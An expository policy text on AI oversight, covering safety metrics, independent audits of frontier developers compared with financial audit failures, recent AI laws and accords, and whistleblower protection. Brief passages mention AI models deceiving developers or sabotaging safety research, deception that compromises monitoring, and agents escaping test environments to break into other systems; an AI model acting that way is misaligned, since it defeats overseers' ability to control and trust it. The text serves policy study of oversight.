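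The case for acting early is that companies and regulators will use some metric anyway. BP and OSHA relied on injury rates because those were the figures they had, and the industry had no standard for process safety until five years after the explosion. Stelling and colleagues add that public scores show which commitments are feasible, since one company has already made them, and give outsiders a baseline for spotting when standards slip. Waiting for mature measures is also a bad plan if the first accident could be a catastrophe, because it relies on the AI industry learning from its accidents as aviation did.

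The two sides disagree less if a standard can set some of the five elements before others. Regulators could already require any developer that publishes a rate of misconduct to define the misconduct, divide the cases by severity, and state the number of runs, the unit, the model version, the instructions and the confidence interval. These requirements do not depend on agreement about the best test, and they would have exposed most of the problems described above. They would also be hard to game, because a developer that added a warning to the test would have to disclose it.

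Thresholds should come after several testers have measured the same models and shown how far their results differ. If independent testers put the same model anywhere from 2 to 8 percent, whether it met a legal limit of 5 percent would mostly depend on the choice of tester. The Basel Committee set its threshold first. It agreed in 2004 to let banks use their own risk models to meet a fixed minimum capital ratio, and published its comparison of the results nine years later, after a financial crisis.

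## Independent audits

Gray Swan could measure cheating in 20 AI models because anyone can buy access to them. The public has no such access to unreleased models, a developer's security logs or the meetings where managers approve launches. It needs an auditor whom the company will let inside and whom it can trust to report what they find.

### What an audit is

In an audit, someone independent of a company examines its claims against stated criteria and gives an opinion others can rely on. People often use the word for other kinds of checking. The table compares these kinds of checking, using a bakery that advertises nut-free cakes and a frontier developer as examples.

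| | The bakery | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A laboratory tests one cake for traces of nuts | A tester measures how often a model succeeds at a hacking task |
| Internal review | The bakery's manager checks that staff follow the nut-free rules | The developer's own safety staff check a model card before release |
| Audit | An outsider with keys to the kitchen compares the claim with the invoices, the storeroom and some test results, then signs an opinion | An outsider with access to models, records and staff examines whether the developer kept to its safety framework, then signs an opinion |
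| Certification | A badge on the wrapper shows that the bakery met a published standard | A certificate shows that the developer or model met a published standard |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures something, from verification, which establishes whether a claim is true. The audits it describes do both, using information that the company does not publish. If a bakery claims that its cakes are nut-free, finding no nuts in one cake reveals little about the next batch, but an auditor who finds almonds in the storeroom has reason to doubt the claim for every cake.

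Most outside scrutiny of frontier models still consists of evaluations. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers, examined a model once, and depended on the developer's goodwill for anything more.

### Four conditions for a useful audit

The argument for compulsory audits starts from a company that knows more than the public and gains by keeping quiet. Sending in an outsider helps only if four things are true:

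- The auditor is competent enough to recognise a problem.
- The auditor has access to the evidence.
- The auditor is independent enough to report what it finds.
- Someone with power over the company hears the auditor and acts.

An audit that does not meet all four of these conditions may achieve nothing. If each condition held in 80 percent of audits, independently of the others, all four would hold in about 41 percent.

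Bernard Madoff's fraud is an extreme example of what can happen without a competent auditor. Madoff claimed to hold about $65 billion for his clients, and a three-person practice with one active accountant signed off on his accounts. That accountant later pleaded guilty to charges that included failing to carry out proper audits. The advisory firm Aksia looked into the practice in 2007, a year before the fraud collapsed, and told its clients not to invest with Madoff. Readers can discount an incompetent auditor's work if they know who the auditor is. This is a reason to require AI developers to name their auditors.

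The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, shows the risk of an auditor relying on evidence chosen by the company it audits. Wirecard claimed that a trustee in Asia held large sums for it in bank accounts. According to the *Financial Times*, between 2016 and 2018 its auditor, EY, did not ask the Singaporean bank directly whether it held the money, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. EY approved the accounts for those years. In the 2019 accounts, the supposed balance was €1.9 billion, now at two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said the documents were false, and in June 2020 EY refused to sign them off. Wirecard admitted the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency within days.

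EY said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud, and the forgers did go to great lengths, but asking a bank to confirm a balance is one of the most basic steps in an audit. An AI auditor who reads only the transcripts that the developer has selected is in EY's position. The equivalent of asking the bank is to take test logs straight from the system that produced them.

### Andersen's fees from Enron

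Arthur Andersen audited Enron, which kept debts out of its accounts through special-purpose entities. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Investigators for Enron's board found that Andersen had also billed $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and the partnerships that Andrew Fastow managed, so it was auditing transactions it had been paid to help design.

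Andersen's senior partners knew Enron was a risky client. In February 2001 a group of them discussed whether to drop it, noted that fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. When an accounting specialist at Andersen objected to Enron's treatment of the Raptors, Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off its Enron work.

Enron's fees were only about 0.6 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of $9.3 billion, so the firm as a whole could easily have afforded to lose them, but the partner in charge and his Houston office could not. A rule limiting how much of an audit firm's income comes from one client would therefore not have addressed the problem, because the pressure fell on the people who wrote the opinion.

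Researchers disagree about whether consulting fees generally corrupt audits. In one 2002 study, companies that bought more consulting from their auditors showed more signs of managed earnings. In another study from that year, auditors with large consulting fees were no less willing to warn that a client might fail. The audit fee can also create a conflict of interest, since the client can hire another auditor.

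Suppose an auditor would lose a client worth $10 million in future profit by reporting honestly. If a false report has a 5 percent chance of discovery, the penalty must exceed $200 million to deter it. Re-checking a fifth of all reports could raise that chance to 20 percent, which would lower the penalty needed to $50 million. If the client can't dismiss the auditor, an honest report no longer risks the $10 million, and even a small penalty would deter a false one.

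### Getting a hearing

In January 2005 outside consultants told the manager of BP's Texas City refinery, who had commissioned their study, that they had never seen a site where so many workers felt "I could die today". The consultants were competent, had spoken to the workers and did not soften their findings, but their report went only to BP's managers. Two months later an explosion at the refinery killed 15 people.

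EY's refusal to sign Wirecard's 2019 accounts had an immediate effect because lenders could withdraw about €2 billion of loans if the company failed to publish audited accounts by 19 June 2020. Few, if any, of an AI developer's lenders or customers have a similar right if a safety audit goes badly. Legislators could attach similar consequences to safety audits, for example by requiring a satisfactory audit before a developer sells to the government.

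### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative over two years at 473 plants. They picked 233 at random and changed four things:

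1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it could not choose a lenient one.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed fee high enough to cover real measurements.
3. They sent engineers to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Their auditors reported that 7 percent of them exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but when engineers measured again, 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

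Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters. The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is modest compared with the usual differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, presumably because they had the most to fear from an accurate report. The state adopted random assignment in 2015.

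The experiment could not show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced the first three together. Its auditors also had an advantage that AI auditors will lack, because they measured chimney emissions, a physical quantity with a legal limit. A second team could rerun an AI developer's tests on the same model with the same instructions, probably for less than a second visit to a factory would cost. But it could only offer a second opinion on a judgment, such as whether a model gives "meaningful" help to a novice.

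Auditors could be assigned at random even if only three firms were qualified to audit frontier developers, and this would prevent a developer from choosing the most lenient one. The independence rules in the Illinois act still leave the choice of auditor to the developer.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

After Enron, Congress kept the system in which a company pays its own auditor and tried to reduce the conflict. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made these changes, besides the executive certifications described earlier:

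- Auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.
- A committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, hires and pays the auditor.
- The lead partner on an audit must hand over to another after five years.
- Members of the audit team must wait a year before taking a senior finance job at the client.
- At larger companies, the auditor also examines the internal controls that produce the accounts.
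- A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), writes auditing standards, inspects audits and punishes bad ones. A levy on listed companies and brokers pays for it.

Examining internal controls was expensive. The SEC had estimated that assessing controls would cost a company about $91,000 a year, excluding the auditor's fees. A 2005 survey of 217 companies, with average revenue of $5 billion, put the average total cost of the first year at $4.36 million. Small companies bore the highest costs relative to their size. Peter Iliev, a finance researcher, compared companies just above and just below the size at which the rule applied, and found that the rule led companies to report profits more cautiously but reduced their market value. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies from the auditor's part of the requirement.

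Many audits are still poor. The PCAOB found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 39 percent of the audits it inspected in 2024, down from 46 percent the year before. At the four largest American firms, the rate fell from 26 to 20 percent. An auditor can skip a step and still reach the right answer, so a poor audit does not necessarily mean that the accounts are wrong. The figures probably also overstate the rate for all audits, because the board chooses many of the audits it inspects based on risk.

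Inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) work only if auditors don't know which audits it will examine. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired people from the PCAOB who passed on its confidential inspection lists, and KPMG staff then reworked the files for those audits. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI developer that learned an auditor's test questions in advance could prepare for them in the same way.

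### How much an AI audit could establish

AI audits have no equivalent of the PCAOB and few agreed standards, so "audited" could describe anything from a week of testing to years of supervision. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance so that readers know how much an auditor has checked.

| Level | Time and access | Could catch | Would miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks; several versions of a model through its normal interface, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in the paperwork | Abilities that only skilled testers can draw out; undisclosed models | $300,000–$600,000 |
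| 2 | Months; partial access to the model's internals, decision records, staff interviews | Favourable results picked from a larger set; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; sustained concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years; full access to models, continuous monitoring, freedom to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
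| 4 | Continuous; several separate teams, unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced. They think level 3 is at least very difficult today and level 4 is infeasible. They consider the testing organisation METR's review of Anthropic's report on its model's sabotage risk to be among the first audits to reach level 1.

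The levels help show which of the earlier failures an audit would have exposed. A level 1 auditor takes the company's statements largely on trust and would probably have accepted Study 329. A level 2 auditor, who reruns a sample of the analysis, would have noticed that the trial's reported outcomes did not appear in the protocol. Continuous monitoring is meant to catch practices such as Lehman's moving of debt off its books for a few days each quarter.

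Brundage and colleagues also warn about "abstraction errors", in which a finding is true of what the auditor examined but not of the company as a whole. An auditor might correctly find that a developer's public chatbot is well protected, but staff might be using a stronger internal model with fewer safeguards. A finding can also become outdated if the developer changes a filter or connects the model to a new tool after the audit. The group therefore wants auditors to examine the whole company, state the assumptions behind each finding, and withdraw the finding automatically when an assumption no longer holds.

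Several members of the group work for organisations that test AI models and could expect to sell such audits, so they have a financial interest in how many are done. The group also describes its cost figures as loose estimates, but they would have to be many times too low for audits to be a significant expense for the biggest developers. An audit costing $5 million a year would equal less than four hours of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

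### The White House accord

The most prominent promise of AI audits so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: a company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls, and have an independent board committee oversee all three.

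Listed companies control their accounts in much the same way. Because this basic arrangement had failed at Enron, Congress added other features in 2002, including a public body that inspects auditors and a ban on auditors auditing their own consulting work. The accord leaves these features out and is voluntary. According to Mascellino, Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

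In early December the companies each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors may therefore start work before the standards exist, and they have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments requires the companies to publish the auditors' findings.

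Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord calls for independent assessment without defining who is qualified to do it, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. A developer could also hire the firm that helped design its safeguards, as Enron did. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these points undefined. The six companies could fix much of this by publishing each audit's scope and the auditor's name, fee and other work for the company.

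### State laws and the European code

In 2024 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed amending SB 1047 to require third-party audits of frontier developers from 2028. Governor Newsom later vetoed the bill. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required these audits from 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, but the requirement was not in the final act.

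In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The 2025 version of AB 1405 covered only audits that another state law requires, as the Senate Judiciary Committee explained. If the final act kept that definition, it would not cover an auditor hired to satisfy the White House accord. The 2025 bill also required auditors to give the state a description of their procedures, detailed enough for a third party to judge whether they follow industry best practice. This requirement would help only if the industry had agreed on a best practice.

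On 7 December 2026 the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee introduced AB 1, a bill that would go much further. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) summarises it. The state would assign evaluators to work inside every developer that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before internal use and before release. California's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a developer disclose information about one. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) strongly supports the bill and reports that the state's Attorney General is a co-sponsor.

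State assignment would prevent developers from choosing their own auditors, as random assignment did in Gujarat, and the power to issue orders would let the state act on evaluators' reports. Banking regulators have also placed examiners inside companies, with mixed results. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that about 110 federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan, but none of them in the office whose traders lost $6.2 billion. Embedded evaluators would need the right to examine risks anywhere in the company, including in projects that the developer regards as minor.

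The EU's code of practice asks developers of models that pose systemic risk to use qualified, independent external evaluators in addition to running their own tests. A developer may skip external evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. The second exception accounts for the shortage of experts, but it also rewards a developer that offers evaluators unattractive terms. Under the code, evaluators mainly test models, so their work is closer to evaluation than to an audit of the whole company.

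### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated its hacking ability as "High" under its own safety framework. Within days The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' policies, accused OpenAI of breaking that framework and therefore SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. According to *Fortune*, the group argued that a "High" rating for hacking required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

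OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguously worded and that it had intended to require those safeguards only when a model combined "High" hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. Citing indirect tests and its own experts' judgment, it said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy and that it was confident it had complied with the law. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for long autonomous tasks, and that a company should clarify an unclear rule before releasing a model.

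A compliance auditor would have to settle several questions that outsiders can't.

1. What did the framework require? The auditor would start with the published text, then look for evidence from before the release of how OpenAI's staff read it. If the text was unclear and nobody had written the narrower reading down, the auditor should prefer the stricter one. A developer could otherwise draft vaguely and choose its meaning later.
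2. Did the model have long-range autonomy? OpenAI had no direct test, so the auditor would need to know who chose the indirect ones, whether they chose them before seeing the results, and what score would have changed the company's mind.
3. Which safeguards were in place on the day of release, and did they work?
4. Was any breach serious enough to report? Under the Illinois act the question would be whether the developer had "substantially complied", and two honest auditors could disagree.

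OpenAI had explained its interpretation in the model card, which made the dispute possible. This openness counts in its favour but does not settle the dispute, because SB 53's defence for good-faith, reasonable statements applies to the ban on misleading statements, not to the separate duty to comply with the framework.

Even a clear finding for OpenAI would not settle whether a company should release a model with strong hacking ability without those safeguards.

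### Scarce expertise

The usual objection to compulsory AI audits is that too few people can do them, and the pool is certainly small. Of the contributors to the guide to SB 53 by Ziosi and others, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI, and one the state office that receives developers' reports. Strict cooling-off periods between jobs would protect independence but shrink the pool further.

But the number of developers is also small. Suppose a level 2 audit takes eight specialists four months. One team could then do three a year, and four teams, or 32 people, could audit a dozen developers annually. Recruiting 32 people whom AI companies would pay more is hard but possible, and a lead auditor can hire specialists in biology or security for part of the work. Levels 3 and 4 would need far more people. The shortage is a good reason to begin with the few most advanced developers, as Brundage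 and colleagues suggest. It is also a good reason to set a date in advance, because auditors will not train staff for a market that may never exist.

Governments could do the audits themselves, and the AI institutes in the UK and the US have already found problems that developers fixed before release. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or keep pace with the technology. They prefer private auditors under public supervision, which is also how financial audits work.

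### Security

Every outsider with access to a model or its safety records is another person a spy could bribe or hack. An auditor who works for several developers would be an especially valuable target, and developers might fear that their secrets would reach a rival.

Companies in other industries share secrets with outsiders under controlled conditions. Before a merger, a small team may read the other company's confidential files in an isolated computer system if its members stay out of related business decisions. AI auditors could work on the developer's premises with monitored devices, or divide the job so that no auditor sees everything. Anthropic already lets at least 200 employees read its unredacted Risk Reports, so a ten-person audit team would add at most 5 percent to the number of readers.

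Audits that need the model's weights are harder. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried running the developer's model and the evaluator's tests inside protected hardware, so that neither party can see the other's material, but only with small systems not in commercial use. Until this method works at full scale, the deepest inspections will have to happen on site, and a developer with poor security should improve it before admitting auditors.

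### False comfort

An audit can also do harm if readers trust it too much. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, certified the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants. Its inspectors mainly reviewed the system's documents and announced their visits in advance, and PIP hid the cheap industrial silicone it put in most of its implants. French officials discovered the silicone in 2010, after surgeons noticed an unusual number of ruptures. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants, and many presumably took the certificate to mean that someone had examined the product.

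How much a clean report should reassure readers depends on how likely the audit was to catch a problem. Suppose 10 of every 100 developers are hiding a serious breach. If audits catch half of them, 5 of the 95 developers with clean reports are still hiding one, so a clean report lowers the chance of a hidden breach from 10 percent to about 5 percent. If audits catch only one in ten, the chance falls only to about 9 percent. A level 1 audit of a developer that is deliberately hiding something may be closer to the second case.

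The danger grows if certification brings legal protection. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, a 2025 version of SB 813 would have shielded developers from claims for personal injury and property damage caused by AI that a state-approved private body had certified. Developers would then have had a strong reason to choose the most lenient certifier, and victims of the certifier's mistakes would have had nobody to sue.

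An auditor can reduce unwarranted confidence in a report by stating on the first page what level of assurance it provides, which models and activities it excludes, and when it expires. If a developer refuses access to something important, the auditor should decline to give an opinion and say why, as EY eventually did at Wirecard.

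## Whistleblower protection

Some of a company's employees already know about problems that an auditor would have to find. A whistleblower is a person inside a company who reports wrongdoing or danger to an authority, the press or senior management. Whistleblower laws make reporting less risky, mostly by forbidding employers to punish whistleblowers.

### Who uncovers fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each case to identify who first revealed it. In 64 cases it was the company's own management or board. The table covers the other 152.

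| Who uncovered the fraud | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 22 | 14% |
| Stock analysts | 21 | 14% |
| The press | 20 | 13% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 20 | 13% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% |
| The SEC | 10 | 7% |
| Customers, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 17 | 11% |

Employees uncovered more frauds than any other group, and their true share is probably higher. The study credits only whoever started the disclosure, so if an employee secretly tipped off a reporter, it would credit the press. It doesn't credit Sherron Watkins, the Enron vice-president known as the company's whistleblower, because a *Wall Street Journal* reporter had raised the alarm first. The sample also leaves out frauds that nobody detected.

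More than a third of these employees hid their names when they spoke up. Of those who gave their names, 82 percent said that the company had responded by firing them, forcing them out or cutting back their responsibilities. Many had to move to another industry, and often to another town.

Short sellers and stock analysts, whom privately held AI developers mostly lack, together found 28 percent of the frauds.

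### The parts of a protection law

Suppose a nurse learns that her hospital is reusing needles. Whether a whistleblower law helps her depends on which workers it covers (she may work for an agency), which subjects it covers, and whom she may tell. It also depends on what she can claim if the hospital fires her, whether she can receive a reward, and whether a secrecy agreement she signed can stop her from reporting. The two main American laws on corporate fraud differ on these points.

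| | Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Dodd-Frank Act (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Anyone with original information, for rewards; employees, for protection |
| Subjects | Fraud on shareholders, some other frauds, breaches of SEC rules | Breaches of securities law |
| Channels | A federal agency, Congress or a manager | The SEC |
| Remedies for retaliation | The job back, lost pay and other losses | The job back and double the lost pay |
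| Reward | None | 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected |
| Silencing agreements | Employees can't sign away their rights | An SEC rule forbids companies to impede reports to it |

Congress wrote the Sarbanes-Oxley Act with Enron in mind. Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, had taken her worries about the company's accounting to its chairman, who gave the inquiry to a law firm that had worked on some of the deals in question. The act therefore required listed companies to set up a confidential channel for employees to reach independent directors.

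The law's early record was poor. Dyck and colleagues found that employees' share of fraud discoveries fell from 18 to 13 percent after it passed, although the later figure rests on only five cases. Richard Moberly, a law professor, found in 2007 that employees had won only 3.6 percent of the retaliation complaints the government decided at the first stage. A right to keep the job may also be worth little to someone whose colleagues shun them, or whose employer goes bankrupt when the fraud comes out.

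Since 2011, SEC Rule 21F-17 has prohibited any action to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because its exit agreements made staff give up any whistleblower award.

### Whether rewards work

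Dodd-Frank's main addition was a reward for whistleblowers. If a tip leads to $20 million in penalties, the SEC pays the whistleblower between $2 million and $6 million from a fund financed by violators' penalties.

The study of 216 frauds offers some evidence that financial rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. Under an older law, the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can collect 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers. These rewards are available mostly in industries that sell a lot to the government, such as health care. Employees uncovered 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent in other industries. The health-care figure is imprecise because it is based on only 17 cases, 7 of them uncovered by employees, but the gap remained after the researchers controlled for regulation and for how hierarchical companies in each industry were.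 In three settled cases, the rewards were $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, after waits of five to ten years.

Later research is mostly consistent with this. Andrew Call and colleagues (2018) found that regulators started proceedings sooner and penalties were higher in false accounting cases that involved a whistleblower, though this may be because whistleblowers are drawn to the worst cases. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) compared parts of the United States where court rulings had made False Claims Act rewards easier or harder to win. Stronger incentives brought more lawsuits, and a larger share of them ended in settlements, which suggests that the extra suits were not mostly worthless.

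Critics of rewards expect a flood of weak claims, and the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives them some support. The agency received about 27,000 tips, but two people sent about 12,000 of them. It denied awards to 275 claimants and barred five people from the programme for frivolous claims. Sorting through weak tips takes staff time, but most of the excess came from a few people, whom an agency can learn to recognise.

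A reward proportional to the penalty may also encourage people to wait while a fraud grows. The SEC cuts awards for unreasonable delay, as it did eight times that year, and may pay more to people who first reported through their company's internal channel.

The SEC's whistleblower programme has paid out much less recently. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) puts the total since the programme began at more than $2.2 billion, paid to over 444 people. In fiscal 2024, 47 people shared over $255 million, an average of about $5.4 million each (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2024). In fiscal 2025, 48 people shared just over $60 million, or about $1.3 million each. *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that the total had risen slightly but the average had fallen to a record low. A few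 very large cases can dominate any one year, so the drop may not reflect a change of policy, but potential whistleblowers will notice it.

No American law offers rewards specifically for reporting dangers from AI. Copying the SEC's formula into California's SB 53 would achieve little, because SB 53's fines are so small. The SEC pays only when penalties exceed $1 million, so a single maximum fine under SB 53 wouldn't qualify. A developer would have to pay about $6.7 million in penalties before a 30 percent award reached $2 million, roughly what one OpenAI researcher risked losing in 2024 by refusing to sign an exit agreement. An effective reward for AI whistleblowers would require much larger fines or a fixed payment.

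### Theranos

Theranos was a Californian company that claimed to run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. Investors valued it at $9 billion in 2014. Its own device could do only about a dozen tests, often unreliably, and the company ran most of the others on ordinary machines from other firms. Theranos never listed its shares, so it filed no annual reports with the SEC. It also made its staff sign strict secrecy agreements.

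Tyler Shultz, a Theranos employee whose grandfather sat on the board, wrote to New York's laboratory regulator under a false name in 2014 about how the company handled its quality tests. He then emailed his concerns to Elizabeth Holmes, the chief executive. Her deputy sent an insulting reply, and Shultz quit. Erika Cheung, who worked in the laboratory, left at about the same time. When the company suspected them of talking to John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal*, its lawyers threatened both with legal action. Shultz's family spent more than $400,000 on his lawyers.

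In September 2015 Cheung wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that regulates medical laboratories. Its inspectors arrived that month, and Carreyrou's first article appeared in October. In January 2016 the agency announced that the laboratory's failings put patients in immediate jeopardy, and in July it revoked the laboratory's licence. The SEC did not bring its fraud case until March 2018. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in 2022.

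Securities law gave Cheung and Shultz little help. Sarbanes-Oxley covered listed companies. Dodd-Frank reaches private ones, but it concerns harm to investors, and Cheung and Shultz were worried about patients. California's general whistleblower law covers reports of suspected lawbreaking to a government agency, so it probably covered Cheung's letter, but it didn't cover talking to a reporter. Wirecard's fraud also reached the press through an in-house lawyer.

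Cheung's letter worked because the agency that received it could inspect the laboratory, understand what it found and shut the laboratory down. No American authority can do all three with a frontier AI developer. California's Attorney General can sue but has no routine right to inspect a developer's tests. New York's new office may come closer, depending on the rules it writes.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

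In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, left the company and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that this put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. According to Bullock and Arnold, the agreement would have indefinitely barred former employees from criticising OpenAI, even on the basis of public facts. After press reports in May, the company apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

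In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter demanding a "right to warn". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

In July the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower awards and ask for the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. If the allegations were accurate, the agreements probably broke Rule 21F-17, as Monolith's had. But that rule protects only reports to the SEC about securities law, so it would not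 protect an employee who wanted to tell a health department that a model could help someone make a pathogen.

OpenAI's promise also bound only OpenAI. Bullock and Arnold point out that the law still let any other developer offer similar terms. They add that even an unenforceable agreement can silence people, because few employees will risk a lawsuit to find out whether it is valid.

### SB 53 and the federal bill

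SB 53 was the first law to address whistleblower protection for AI. The federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Senator Coons's office (2025) justified the bill on the grounds that technology companies know much more than regulators about the risks of their products.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
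|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors, current or former |
| Subjects | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | A substantial and specific danger that the company has not dealt with properly; breaches of federal law; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |
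| Channels | The Attorney General, federal authorities, managers and some colleagues | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers |
| Remedies for retaliation | A lawsuit, with legal fees if the employee wins | The job back, double the lost pay, damages and legal fees |
| Reward | None | None |
| Silencing agreements | Developers may not use contracts to prevent protected reports | Employees can't sign away their rights, and employers can't force them into private arbitration |

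SB 53 requires large developers to run an internal channel through which these employees can report anonymously, a useful feature that the federal bill lacks.

The California act's main weakness is its narrow coverage. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Under the definition of who is covered that Public.Law reproduces, an engineer who notices that someone has switched off a model's monitoring would have no protection under this part of the act unless managing such risks was part of the job. The people who exposed the corporate frauds described above included a branch manager, two engineers and a management trainee. Few had any responsibility for preventing fraud, so a similar definition would have excluded most of them.

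Other employees may still have some protection. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities, and SB 53 made it unlawful for a large developer to violate its own safety framework. An engineer who tells the Attorney General that the company skipped a test it had promised to run is therefore probably reporting a violation of law. On this reading, each new disclosure duty also gives more employees violations they can report with legal protection.

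The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows what neither route covers. Suppose an OpenAI employee had learned beforehand that the company's agents could get out of their test environment. SB 53 would protect the employee only if they worked in risk management and believed that the danger was catastrophic or that the company had broken the act. Sayidali and colleagues raise a similar example and say it is unclear whether existing law would protect such an employee. The federal bill probably would, because a model that can break into other companies' systems is a fairly specific danger even if nobody expects it to cause 50 deaths.

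An employee who sues also has to show why the company acted. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her objections played no part and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. The federal bill uses a rule from aviation law, under which the employee has to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

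Congress has not passed the bill. Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025, and it was referred to committee the same day. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, recorded no later action. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. S. 1792 will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

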